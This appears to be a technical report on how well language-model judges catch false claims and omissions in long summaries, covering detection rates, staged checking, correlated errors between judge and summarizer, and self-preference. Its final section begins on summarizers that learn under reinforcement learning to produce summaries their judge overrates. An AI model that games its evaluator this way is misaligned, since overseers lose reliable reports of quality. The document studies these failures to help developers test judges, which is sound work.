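| Reader's quotations (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.26 | about 57 | about 315 |
| Five retrieved passages (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.25 | about 41 | about 219 |
| Whole book (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.39 | about 28 | about 47 |
| Whole book (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.58 | about 41 | about 31 |

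Calling every claim false would also score 0.17, so the first row shows no skill. Retrieval's F1 is almost as low, but its problem was false alarms, with the judge rejecting a third of the true claims. This was presumably because the five short passages often left out the evidence. No short passage can prove some claims. Readers reported that they could tell immediately whether a claim about a book's themes was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it.

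Giving GPT-4 Turbo the whole book removed most of the false alarms, but the model then caught only 28 of the false claims instead of 41. It tended to reject claims when it saw excerpts and to accept them when it saw the full text. A developer who moves from retrieval to full text can expect the type of error to change as well as the number.

Claude 3 Opus did best, but Kim and colleagues still considered it too unreliable to replace readers. Neither model given the whole book caught any of the false claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. There were very few such claims, so this is only weak evidence that the errors left in the best summaries are also the hardest to catch.

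Both judges are long out of date, but newer models still lose accuracy as texts get longer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks among fixed answers without writing text. On one set of questions about documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. In another test, all three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input. A judge with the same weakness would tend to miss a false claim about the middle of a novel.

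### Two summaries with forty claims each

To see what error rates like these mean for preference labels, take two summaries of the same book with 40 claims each. The worse summary has 4 false claims and the better one has 2. Suppose a judge flags half of all false claims and 5% of true ones, which is slightly worse than Claude 3 Opus did, and prefers the summary with fewer flags. The expected numbers of flags are

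worse summary: 0.5 × 4 + 0.05 × 36 = 3.8

better summary: 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 2.9

On average, the judge flags more claims in the worse summary, but results for single pairs vary a lot. If the judge's errors are independent, it flags more claims in the worse summary 57% of the time, more in the better one 26% of the time, and the same number in both 17% of the time. If each tie counts as half a success, it ranks the pair correctly only about two times in three, even though one summary has twice as many errors as the other.

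False alarms cause much of the ranking error, because true claims far outnumber false ones. In the better summary, 1.9 of the 2.9 expected flags are false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct rankings to about 74%. Catching 80% of false claims instead of half would raise it to about 76%. A developer may find the first improvement easier to make, for instance by having the judge recheck each flagged claim with more of the text.

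A judge this noisy can still compare two summarizers. If one always makes four errors and the other always makes two, the one that makes two will almost certainly average fewer flags over 100 books. This assumes the judge's false alarm rate is the same for both. Suppose the better summarizer writes more about themes and motives, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of its true claims instead of 5%. Its expected number of flags is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.08 × 38 = 4.04, which is more than the worse summarizer's 3.8, and averaging over more books would make the wrong ranking more likely.

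A summarizer can learn from labels that are wrong a third of the time if the errors are random, as Gao, Alon and Metzler found with Reddit summaries. But the errors that judges miss in long summaries probably aren't random. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the distortions that are still hard to detect reliably. If a judge almost never flags reversed causes, training on its labels will do almost nothing to stop the summarizer from reversing them.

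Assuming that a judge catches half of the false claims is not especially pessimistic for 2026 either. *FACTWASH* (2026) examined the notes that AI agents store for later use, some of which present hearsay as fact. On notes from a real system, a judge was almost always right when it flagged a note, but it missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had called misleading. It explained, for example, that a note kept the "core fact". A larger model missed fewer but still missed some. These notes are much shorter than a book summary, so length does not explain the misses. The judge checked whether the main claim had been kept. A judge that does the same with the murder summary will see an ex-boyfriend who becomes a suspect and let the claim pass.

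### Judging in stages

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarized each section of a novel, then summarized groups of those summaries until only one was left. To judge any single step, a rater had to read only the text that went into it. An AI judge can work the same way, and each step is short enough that it won't miss material in the middle.

The weakness is that each check compares a summary only with its immediate input, which above the first level is another summary. If the summary of chapter 3 names the wrong character as the thief, a later summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to its input and passes. Omissions also build up. A key left on a table in chapter 2 may seem trivial until it opens a door in chapter 30, so the first summary drops it and no later judge can notice the omission. If each of three levels keeps 90% of what matters,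 the final summary keeps only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) addresses the first of these problems by tracing each claim in the final summary back to the source text. The program numbers every sentence in the source and the intermediate summaries. For each claim, a language model picks out the relevant sentences one level down and decides whether they support the claim. The program then moves to the texts those sentences were summarized from and repeats the process until it reaches the source. If the model finds no support several times in a row, the program stops and labels the claim unsupported.

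The result shows where an error probably entered. If the summaries of two chapters support a claim but the chapters themselves do not, the model probably made the mistake when it summarized the chapters. Tracing also handles claims that combine several passages. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the final text says a company bought two startups as part of an expansion into healthcare. One intermediate text mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third the strategy, so a judge that checked them one by one would find the claim unsupported each time.

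The program outperformed the methods it was compared with on two new datasets. One contains 734 claims about 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens. People labeled the claims, except where a reader in FABLES had already confirmed the same information and the label was carried over. Tracing could also help people check a judge's work. The language model returns the numbers of the sentences it picked, along with its own summary of them. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and looks up the rest, so the quoted sentences are always real. A person can then check a claim about a whole novel by reading a few sentences. But if the judge overlooks a sentence that contradicts the claim, the person won't see it either.

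### What the summary leaves out

Every method so far starts from the claims in the summary, so none of them can detect omissions. In free comments, the readers in FABLES mentioned missing information for 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 65–85% of those by the other models. For each model, at least a third of the summaries left out key events. The readers weren't asked to list every gap, so these figures are minimums. The two models that could take in most or all of a book at once also gave too much space to the ending at the expense of the beginning. A claim-by-claim judge would give such a summary a perfect score if all its claims were true.

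One remedy is to reverse the check, so that the judge extracts claims from the source and looks for each of them in the summary. The result depends on which claims it extracts. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, while the open model Gemma extracted 14. With lists of those lengths, a summary that matched only the same 12 claims on both would have 86% coverage by Gemma's list and 55% by GPT-4o's. A longer list isn't necessarily better, because a summary may lose points for leaving out trivia. For a novel, the judge also has to identify what matters before it can check for omissions.

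For documents of a known type, a checklist sets in advance what a summary should include. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used one for civil rights lawsuits, where a single case can fill dozens of documents. Legal experts had designed a list of 26 items that a summary should include when they apply, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. A language model extracts these items from the summary being judged and from one written by a legal expert, then compares the two. Dou and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier on 100 cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

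Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its summaries contained only 55% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries, even though the prompt had defined the items. Of the checklist information it included, 67% matched the experts'. Some of the rest may have been true details that the experts left out. For most of the models, omissions were the larger problem. The models usually reported simple items such as the filing date, but often left out rarer ones such as settlements and related cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall checklist score was about 10% lower for the longest cases than for the shortest.

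The checklist also has gaps. In 78% of cases, the expert's summary contained facts that fit none of the 26 items, an average of 6.8 per summary, so Dou and colleagues score these extra facts separately. They can do this only because an expert has written a summary of the same case, which takes one to four hours. Without one, a judge can't know that a summary should have included an unusual feature of the case.

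A judge can also fill in the checklist from the case documents. A judge that read a case chunk by chunk found, on average, 28 percentage points more of the items than the leading models' summaries contained. This suggests that a judge can find many omissions by reading the documents more closely than the summarizer did. Dou and colleagues also built an agent that searches the documents by keyword, reads selected parts and takes notes. It did about as well as reading everything while using 36–54% fewer tokens, but it was less accurate than extracting the items from an expert's summary.

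Chunk-by-chunk reading works better for lawsuits than for novels. A filing date or settlement amount usually appears in one place, but a friendship that slowly turns into rivalry may not be visible in any single chunk. A judge that reads chunks separately can therefore fail to notice when a summary omits the change or gets it wrong.

### How far judges have come on long inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reported some of the most discouraging results on long inputs. They built Long-RewardBench, a set of tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers or ranks several, given a source of up to 128,000 tokens. In a first experiment, they tested four open models on two controlled tasks, answering questions about one document and reasoning over artificial text. Most performed well on inputs under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, the score expected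 from random guessing, and none was consistently above 50% at greater lengths.

Those figures reflect both poor judgments and unusable answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often broke the required answer format or ignored the source. A developer could fix some formatting failures by prompting the judge again, but would still have to deal with judges that ignored the source.

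A year later, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current judges on 243 pairs from the same benchmark, with sources of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 chose correctly in 81% of pairs without reasoning and 83% with it. These pairs came from all seven of the benchmark's task types, so the closer baseline is the accuracy by length that Tang and colleagues reported across all seven, not the below-chance results on two controlled tasks.

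| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Tang and colleagues) | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Tang and colleagues) | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Tang and colleagues) | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (Subramanian) | 80% | 71% | 65% | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning (Subramanian) | 85% | 85% | 77% | 80% | 78% |

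Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the older general models, would have scored about 61% on the mix of lengths in Subramanian's sample, roughly 20 points below GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 had a smaller lead over Qwen, scoring 72% overall, about the same as Jev, which costs far less to run. Subramanian showed GPT-5.6 and Opus each pair in only one order. The last two rows of the table also leave out 27 pairs that were too long for one of the other models, so only nine pairs remain at 64,000 tokens, too few to show much about either model at that length.

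Even GPT-5.6's steady score across lengths should be interpreted cautiously, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% at 8,000 tokens and 81% at 128,000, though it probably did not judge better when it had more to read. It scored only 38% on safety questions, and Tang and colleagues took three quarters of these from sources of around 4,000 tokens and none from sources longer than 16,000. A similar change in the mix of tasks could hide a real decline in GPT-5.6's performance on longer sources.

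The larger problem for summarization is how the benchmark decides which summary is better. To produce summaries of different quality, the researchers cut off up to half of the source before a model summarized it. They then ranked the summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, without anyone reading the documents. A judge gets credit under these labels for noticing that a summary stops halfway through the story, but not for spotting a wrong motive in a summary that otherwise matches the reference. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the labels on 62% of the summarization pairs, and the best of the small judges that Tang and colleagues trained for long inputs reached 68.5%. The 81% for GPT-5.6 covers all seven task types together.

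There is good evidence that the best judges handle long inputs much better than they did in 2025, but this benchmark can't show whether they would now catch the false claims that Claude 3 Opus missed. A developer can find out by repeating the FABLES procedure with books published after the judge's training data ends. At $200 a book, ten books would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of finding readers, and yield around 1,200 labeled claims. If a tenth of those were false, the developer could measure the judge's detection rate to within about nine percentage points.

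*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether a model maintains its memory of a long text well. Most judges were still right more than half the time at 64,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 many became inconsistent when the order of the answers changed. Running each pair in both orders therefore matters even more for long inputs, although it doubles the cost of judging, which is already high for long sources. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had judges compare records of AI agents at work. Accuracy dropped sharply above 32,000 tokens, most steeply for judges that read two full records in one prompt. Two summaries of the same book add little to the length of the book, so pairwise judging should reduce accuracy less for summaries.

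Some summaries are long, such as a 20-page digest of a court file. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens, though none of the tasks was summarization. In most tasks the evaluator had to pick the best of four answers. A reward model with only 3 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied the labels for four of the five task types, so a high score on those partly reflects agreement with the two models. Huang and colleagues also planted single errors at different points in answers of different lengths. Whether an evaluator noticed an error depended on its position and, for models that wrote out their verdicts, also on the length of the answer. A developer checking a long digest could therefore have the judge read it one section at a time.

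### Training on feedback about long inputs

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these methods into a reward. A judge model, GLM-4, gives each answer four scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is their average.

- Helpfulness and logic: the judge reads the request and the answer, without the source.
- Faithfulness: the judge splits the answer into statements and checks each against the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens. A statement earns 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and the score is ten times the average.
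- Completeness: the judge goes through the source in chunks of 4,096 tokens, notes what is relevant to the request, and then compares the answer with its combined notes.

The model being trained wrote ten answers to each request, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers also tried two cheaper ways of choosing pairs and had GPT-4o rate the resulting models. The summarization ratings were as follows.

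| How the preference pairs were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| By a reward model that never saw the source | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Always preferring a larger model's answer | 40.3 | 47.8 |
| By LongReward | 43.2 | 48.5 |

Training on LongReward's pairs clearly improved the summaries by GPT-4o's ratings, but using a reward model that was not given the document came within 0.5 and 0.3 points of the same scores. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from qualities visible in the summary alone, such as clear writing and a sensible structure. The documents averaged about 9,000 words, much shorter than a novel, and GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference instead of checking its claims against the source, so a gain in faithfulness could have gone unnoticed. Access to the source helped more with questions about several documents, where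 Llama scored 55.8 with LongReward and 49.6 with the reward model that was not given the source.

The way LongReward combines its scores may also contribute. In the example of two 40-claim summaries, a perfect judge would give the one with four false claims 10 × 36/40 = 9.0 for faithfulness and the one with two false claims 9.5. Averaging in three other scores shrinks the difference to 0.125. With the imperfect judge, the expected difference is about 0.06. An extra point for helpfulness adds 0.25, so a summary that reads slightly better will usually win despite having twice as many false claims. A developer who cares most about faithfulness could give it more weight, or reject any summary with a confirmed false claim before comparing the rest.

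Zhang and colleagues also had people compare the trained and untrained models, and these evaluators preferred the trained ones on all four qualities. The comparison covered many kinds of requests, so it supports the method in general more than its use for summaries.

Later work has moved toward tasks with checkable answers. Tang and colleagues used a judge they had trained to choose the better of two outputs for 4,000 long prompts, then trained a model to imitate the chosen ones. The model improved on a general test of long documents, while a judge trained only on short texts gave no useful guidance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, mostly did without a judge. They trained models on about 14,000 problems with known answers and inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, and usually based the reward on how many words of the known answer appeared in the model's. A judge graded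 only two of the eight datasets, by comparing the model's answer with the correct one rather than with the source. Their three models each gained between 3 and 7 points on average across seven tests of long inputs.

None of those datasets includes summarization tasks, which have no single correct answer to match. But they do train models to find scattered evidence and draw the right conclusion from it, which is the skill a judge of long summaries needs most. A developer could therefore use them to train the judge instead of the summarizer, and then test the judge on claims about books that somebody has read.

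## Testing for errors that judge and summarizer share

A judge with a good agreement score can still be unsuitable for a particular summarizer. Both are language models trained on much the same text, so they may misread the same sentences. If the summarizer misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a judge that misreads the sentence the same way will approve the claim. Developers therefore need to know how often the two fail on the same items, as well as how often each one fails.

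### Measuring the overlap

Suppose two evaluators check 1,000 statements and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or 10 statements. To see how far real evaluators depart from this, write a 1 for each statement the first evaluator gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then make the same list for the second. The correlation between the two lists is the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both evaluators are wrong about exactly the same statements. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

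share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two evaluators each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of items. In 1,000 items, they would share 64 errors, compared with 10 if their errors were independent, even though each evaluator is equally accurate in both cases.

Suppose a summarizer and its judge each misread 10% of passages. If their errors are independent, the judge could catch 90% of the summarizer's misreadings. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it could catch only 36%. A judge that misreads 20% of passages, but independently of the summarizer, could catch 80%. A developer who chose between the correlated judge and this one by accuracy alone would pick the one that catches fewer of the summarizer's misreadings.

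### Models often make the same mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. Their similarity measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa. They define chance agreement as how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer to multiple-choice questions.

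For example, two models might each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a confident answer.

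Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

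Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that a capable summarizer also makes. They also found that when a large model trained on a smaller model's answers to classification tasks, it improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.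 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. The second problem could also affect summaries if a summarizer understands a document better than its judge does. The judge would then mistake some correct claims for errors, and training would discourage them.

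Models also share errors outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for errors that a developer can find without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the first claim ranks the number 61 below 72 and the second ranks it above. A model that judges the two claims separately and accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, the developer can tell that they have accepted the same false claim without knowing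 which one it is.

Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If the models judge pairs that each contain one true and one false claim, the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the consistency floor captures 6 of the 10 shared errors.

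The check can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth. More unlabeled verdicts would not help, since they don't show which claim is true.

The check therefore works best on evaluators that contradict themselves. The researchers tested 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. With the models' plain yes-or-no answers, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, partly because the models said yes too readily. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. A judge trained to answer consistently might show almost no contradictions and still share many errors with another model.

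Agreement between two models was sometimes poor evidence that a claim was true. With the same correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false on three of the datasets. On a fourth, made up of simple factual statements, fewer than 3% were false.

### Why changing the model family helped so little

Developers often choose a judge from a different model family than the summarizer's, such as Qwen for a Llama summarizer, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, instead of the models' answers.

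| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families, but false agreement stayed at about 9% because changing families does not reduce the overlap that two imperfect evaluators would have by chance. This overlap, the first term (p₁p₂) in the formula for shared errors, made up about half of all false agreement. When the researchers used only the three families with several models each, the mass-mean probes' correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% across families, while the chance term rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

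A small difference in accuracy can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Suppose a developer wants to add a second judge to one that misses 30% of errors. A candidate from the same family misses 25%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the current judge's, so together the two would miss 14.6%. A candidate from another family misses 35%, with a correlation of 0.26, so that pair would miss 16.2%. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

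Adding more judges runs into the same limit. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.36 = 2.8. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt, because errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

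In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such error. In half of these errors, the judges called something a contradiction when it was not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of answers gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A developer who treats a unanimous panel as proof that a preference label is right will be overconfident.

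### Judges and their own summaries

Shared errors should be most likely when the same model writes and judges the summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who had written which, and all three favored their own. For any two of the models, the average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on at least some articles each preferred its own summary to the other's, and at least one of them was wrong.

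Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor writing they recognize. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew in proportion. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality and acknowledged that a model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better.

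Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined self-preference using math problems, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Strong models favored their own answers more than weak ones did, usually with good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own math answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on factual questions. Such a judge does well on average because its own answers are seldom wrong, but it is least useful on the items it answered wrongly.

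### Separating self-preference from difficulty

A judge might choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard and the answer looks convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, it didn't choose its own answer because it wrote it.

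Across about 37,000 comparisons, this control accounted for 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but some models still favored themselves. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had found that having judges reason first helped, but under the stricter test the results were mixed, and some Qwen models favored themselves more.

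Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, using only articles where the judge's own summary was worse. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49%, compared with about 67% for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, and so did both models on a second set of articles. The samples contained only 59 to 173 articles. GPT-5, which comes from the same company as both judges, decided which summaries were inferior, so the test could not detect a preference that all three share.

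These results show little evidence that the judges favor their own summaries, but they do suggest that the judges miss errors. GPT-4 was about as likely to choose its own inferior summary as the better one, and even more likely to choose another model's inferior summary. A developer can remove self-preference by replacing the judge, but missed errors may be harder to fix because a new judge doesn't help with errors that most models make.

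Another way to separate the two is to compare a judge's opinion of its own summaries with other judges' opinions of the same summaries. The results vary by model:

- In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other judges did, and Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.
- Zarei and colleagues had one model, GPT-OSS-120b, that both wrote and judged summaries of *Guardian* articles. Its summaries won about as often when it was the judge as when the other three judges decided, with a difference of at most 1.5 points. Ordinary disagreements between judges were much larger. GPT-4o-mini favored summaries by Qwen3-235B by up to 15 points more than the other judges did.
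- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it.

These comparisons treat other models as the standard, so they would miss a preference that all the models share. Having no standard is worse because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a judge that correctly rates its own good work above weaker work would look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold judgments", but the result is only as good as those judgments. Human scores are the safer standard, although people can share a judge's errors too.

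Hiding authors' names from the judges is easy but may do little to reduce self-preference. In the medical experiment, showing the judges who had written each answer made self-preference slightly weaker. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored models' selections instead of their writing. Self-preference disappeared when the judges saw no labels. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Both results may be explained by judges responding to features of the writing itself, which remain when the names are hidden.

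A judge may also favor machine writing in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested nine models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and found that they preferred model-written summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer phrases with the human-written ones. If a judge with this bias labeled pairs of model and human summaries, like those in some of OpenAI's comparisons, the summarizer would learn to avoid the human style whether or not that style was better.

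### Summaries, quizzes and isolated claims

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from tasks other than summarization, because errors are easier to count when a task has an answer key.

| Study | What the models judged or answered | What settled which was right |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Exam questions | Answer key |
| Kim and colleagues | Exam questions, and how well résumés fit jobs | Answer key, and human ratings for résumés |
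| Gorbett and colleagues | Isolated claims, some about a short passage | Dataset labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Math, factual questions and code | Answer keys and software tests |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Mostly the same kinds of task, plus translation, chat and some news summaries | Answer keys, or other models for open-ended tasks |
| Panickssery and colleagues | News summaries | Nothing |
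| Zarei and colleagues | News summaries | Nothing, only comparison with other judges |

The figures from quizzes may not carry over to summaries. A model answers quiz questions from memory, so two models can share an error because both learned the same misconception. A model judging a summary is given the source document, which should prevent some of those errors. A summary can also go wrong in many more ways than a quiz question with only a few wrong answers, so two models are less likely to make the same error independently.

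A judge and summarizer may share errors more often than models do on quizzes, because the judge only has to accept an error that the summarizer has already written in fluent prose, not invent it. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing, but they tested only fixed claims. The summary experiments measured which summary a judge preferred, not which false claims it missed. In *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus failed to catch the false claims in its own summaries, but GPT-4 Turbo missed them too, so this isn't clear evidence of a shared blind spot. The published figures give developers a reason to test their own judge and summarizer, but they can't replace that test.

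### Four tests a developer can run

The simplest test is to plant errors. A developer takes summaries that a person has confirmed are faithful, changes one detail in each, and counts how many of the changes the judge detects. Including the unchanged summaries shows how often the judge reports an error where there is none.

A random change to a summary, such as a wrong year, is often easy to spot, whereas a summarizer's real mistakes are details to which a language model assigned high probability. To test the judge on more realistic errors, the developer can sample ten summaries of each document from the summarizer, look for details on which they conflict, have a person check which version is wrong, and put that version into a faithful summary. If the judge catches 90% of the random changes but only 50% of these errors, it is worse at catching the kind of mistake the summarizer tends to make.

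The same planted errors can test a judge from another model family. Suppose the current judge misses 60 of 200 errors and the new one misses 70. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 21 of the same errors. If both actually miss 45, the new judge catches only 15 of the 60 errors that the current one missed, and adding it may not be worth the cost of running it.

It isn't enough to choose a judge other than the exact model that wrote the summaries. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) used GPT-5 as its judge partly because GPT-5 had written none of the summaries. But GPT-5-mini, a close relative, wrote all the summaries in the study's comparison of the judge with human readers. Two radiologists independently rated 105 of those summaries, which provided a check that did not depend on any model.

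Complement checks, which ask a judge about a claim and its negation, require only extra calls to the judge. For summaries, both claims should be about what the source says. "The man is married" and "the man is not married" are both unsupported if the post doesn't mention marriage, so a judge that rejects both is right. But exactly one of "the post says the man is married" and "the post does not say the man is married" is true. The developer gives two judges each claim in a separate prompt and counts the pairs for which both judges accept both claims. A high count shows that the judges share errors. They may also share errors when the count is low, because the check misses pairs for which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

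Swapping the order of two summaries to correct for position bias can also reveal shared errors. If two judges both choose whichever summary comes first in both orders, they have made the same mistake in one of the orders, and the developer knows this without human labels.

The most informative test uses real errors that people have already found. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) draws on FaithBench, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in summaries of each article by ten models. A developer can use such data to compare how often a judge misses errors from its own family and from others. Adding a second judge shows whether one group of errors is simply harder. In this invented example, judge A and summarizer A belong to the same family:

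| | Missed errors by summarizer A | Missed errors by summarizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 40% |
| Judge B | 45% | 45% |

Judge A misses 20 percentage points more of summarizer A's errors than of the other summarizer's, but judge B misses both summarizers' errors at the same rate. This suggests that judge A shares a blind spot with summarizer A. If judge B had also missed 20 points more of summarizer A's errors, the better explanation would be that those errors are harder to detect. With 100 errors from each summarizer, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a much smaller sample would not show it reliably. The developer should repeat the test on new summaries after training, because training may change the errors the summarizer makes.

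## Detecting a summarizer that has learned to please its judge

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely, and a summary can score well because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Training therefore shifts the summarizer's errors toward those found in summaries the judge overrates.

### Why the best-scoring summary is overrated

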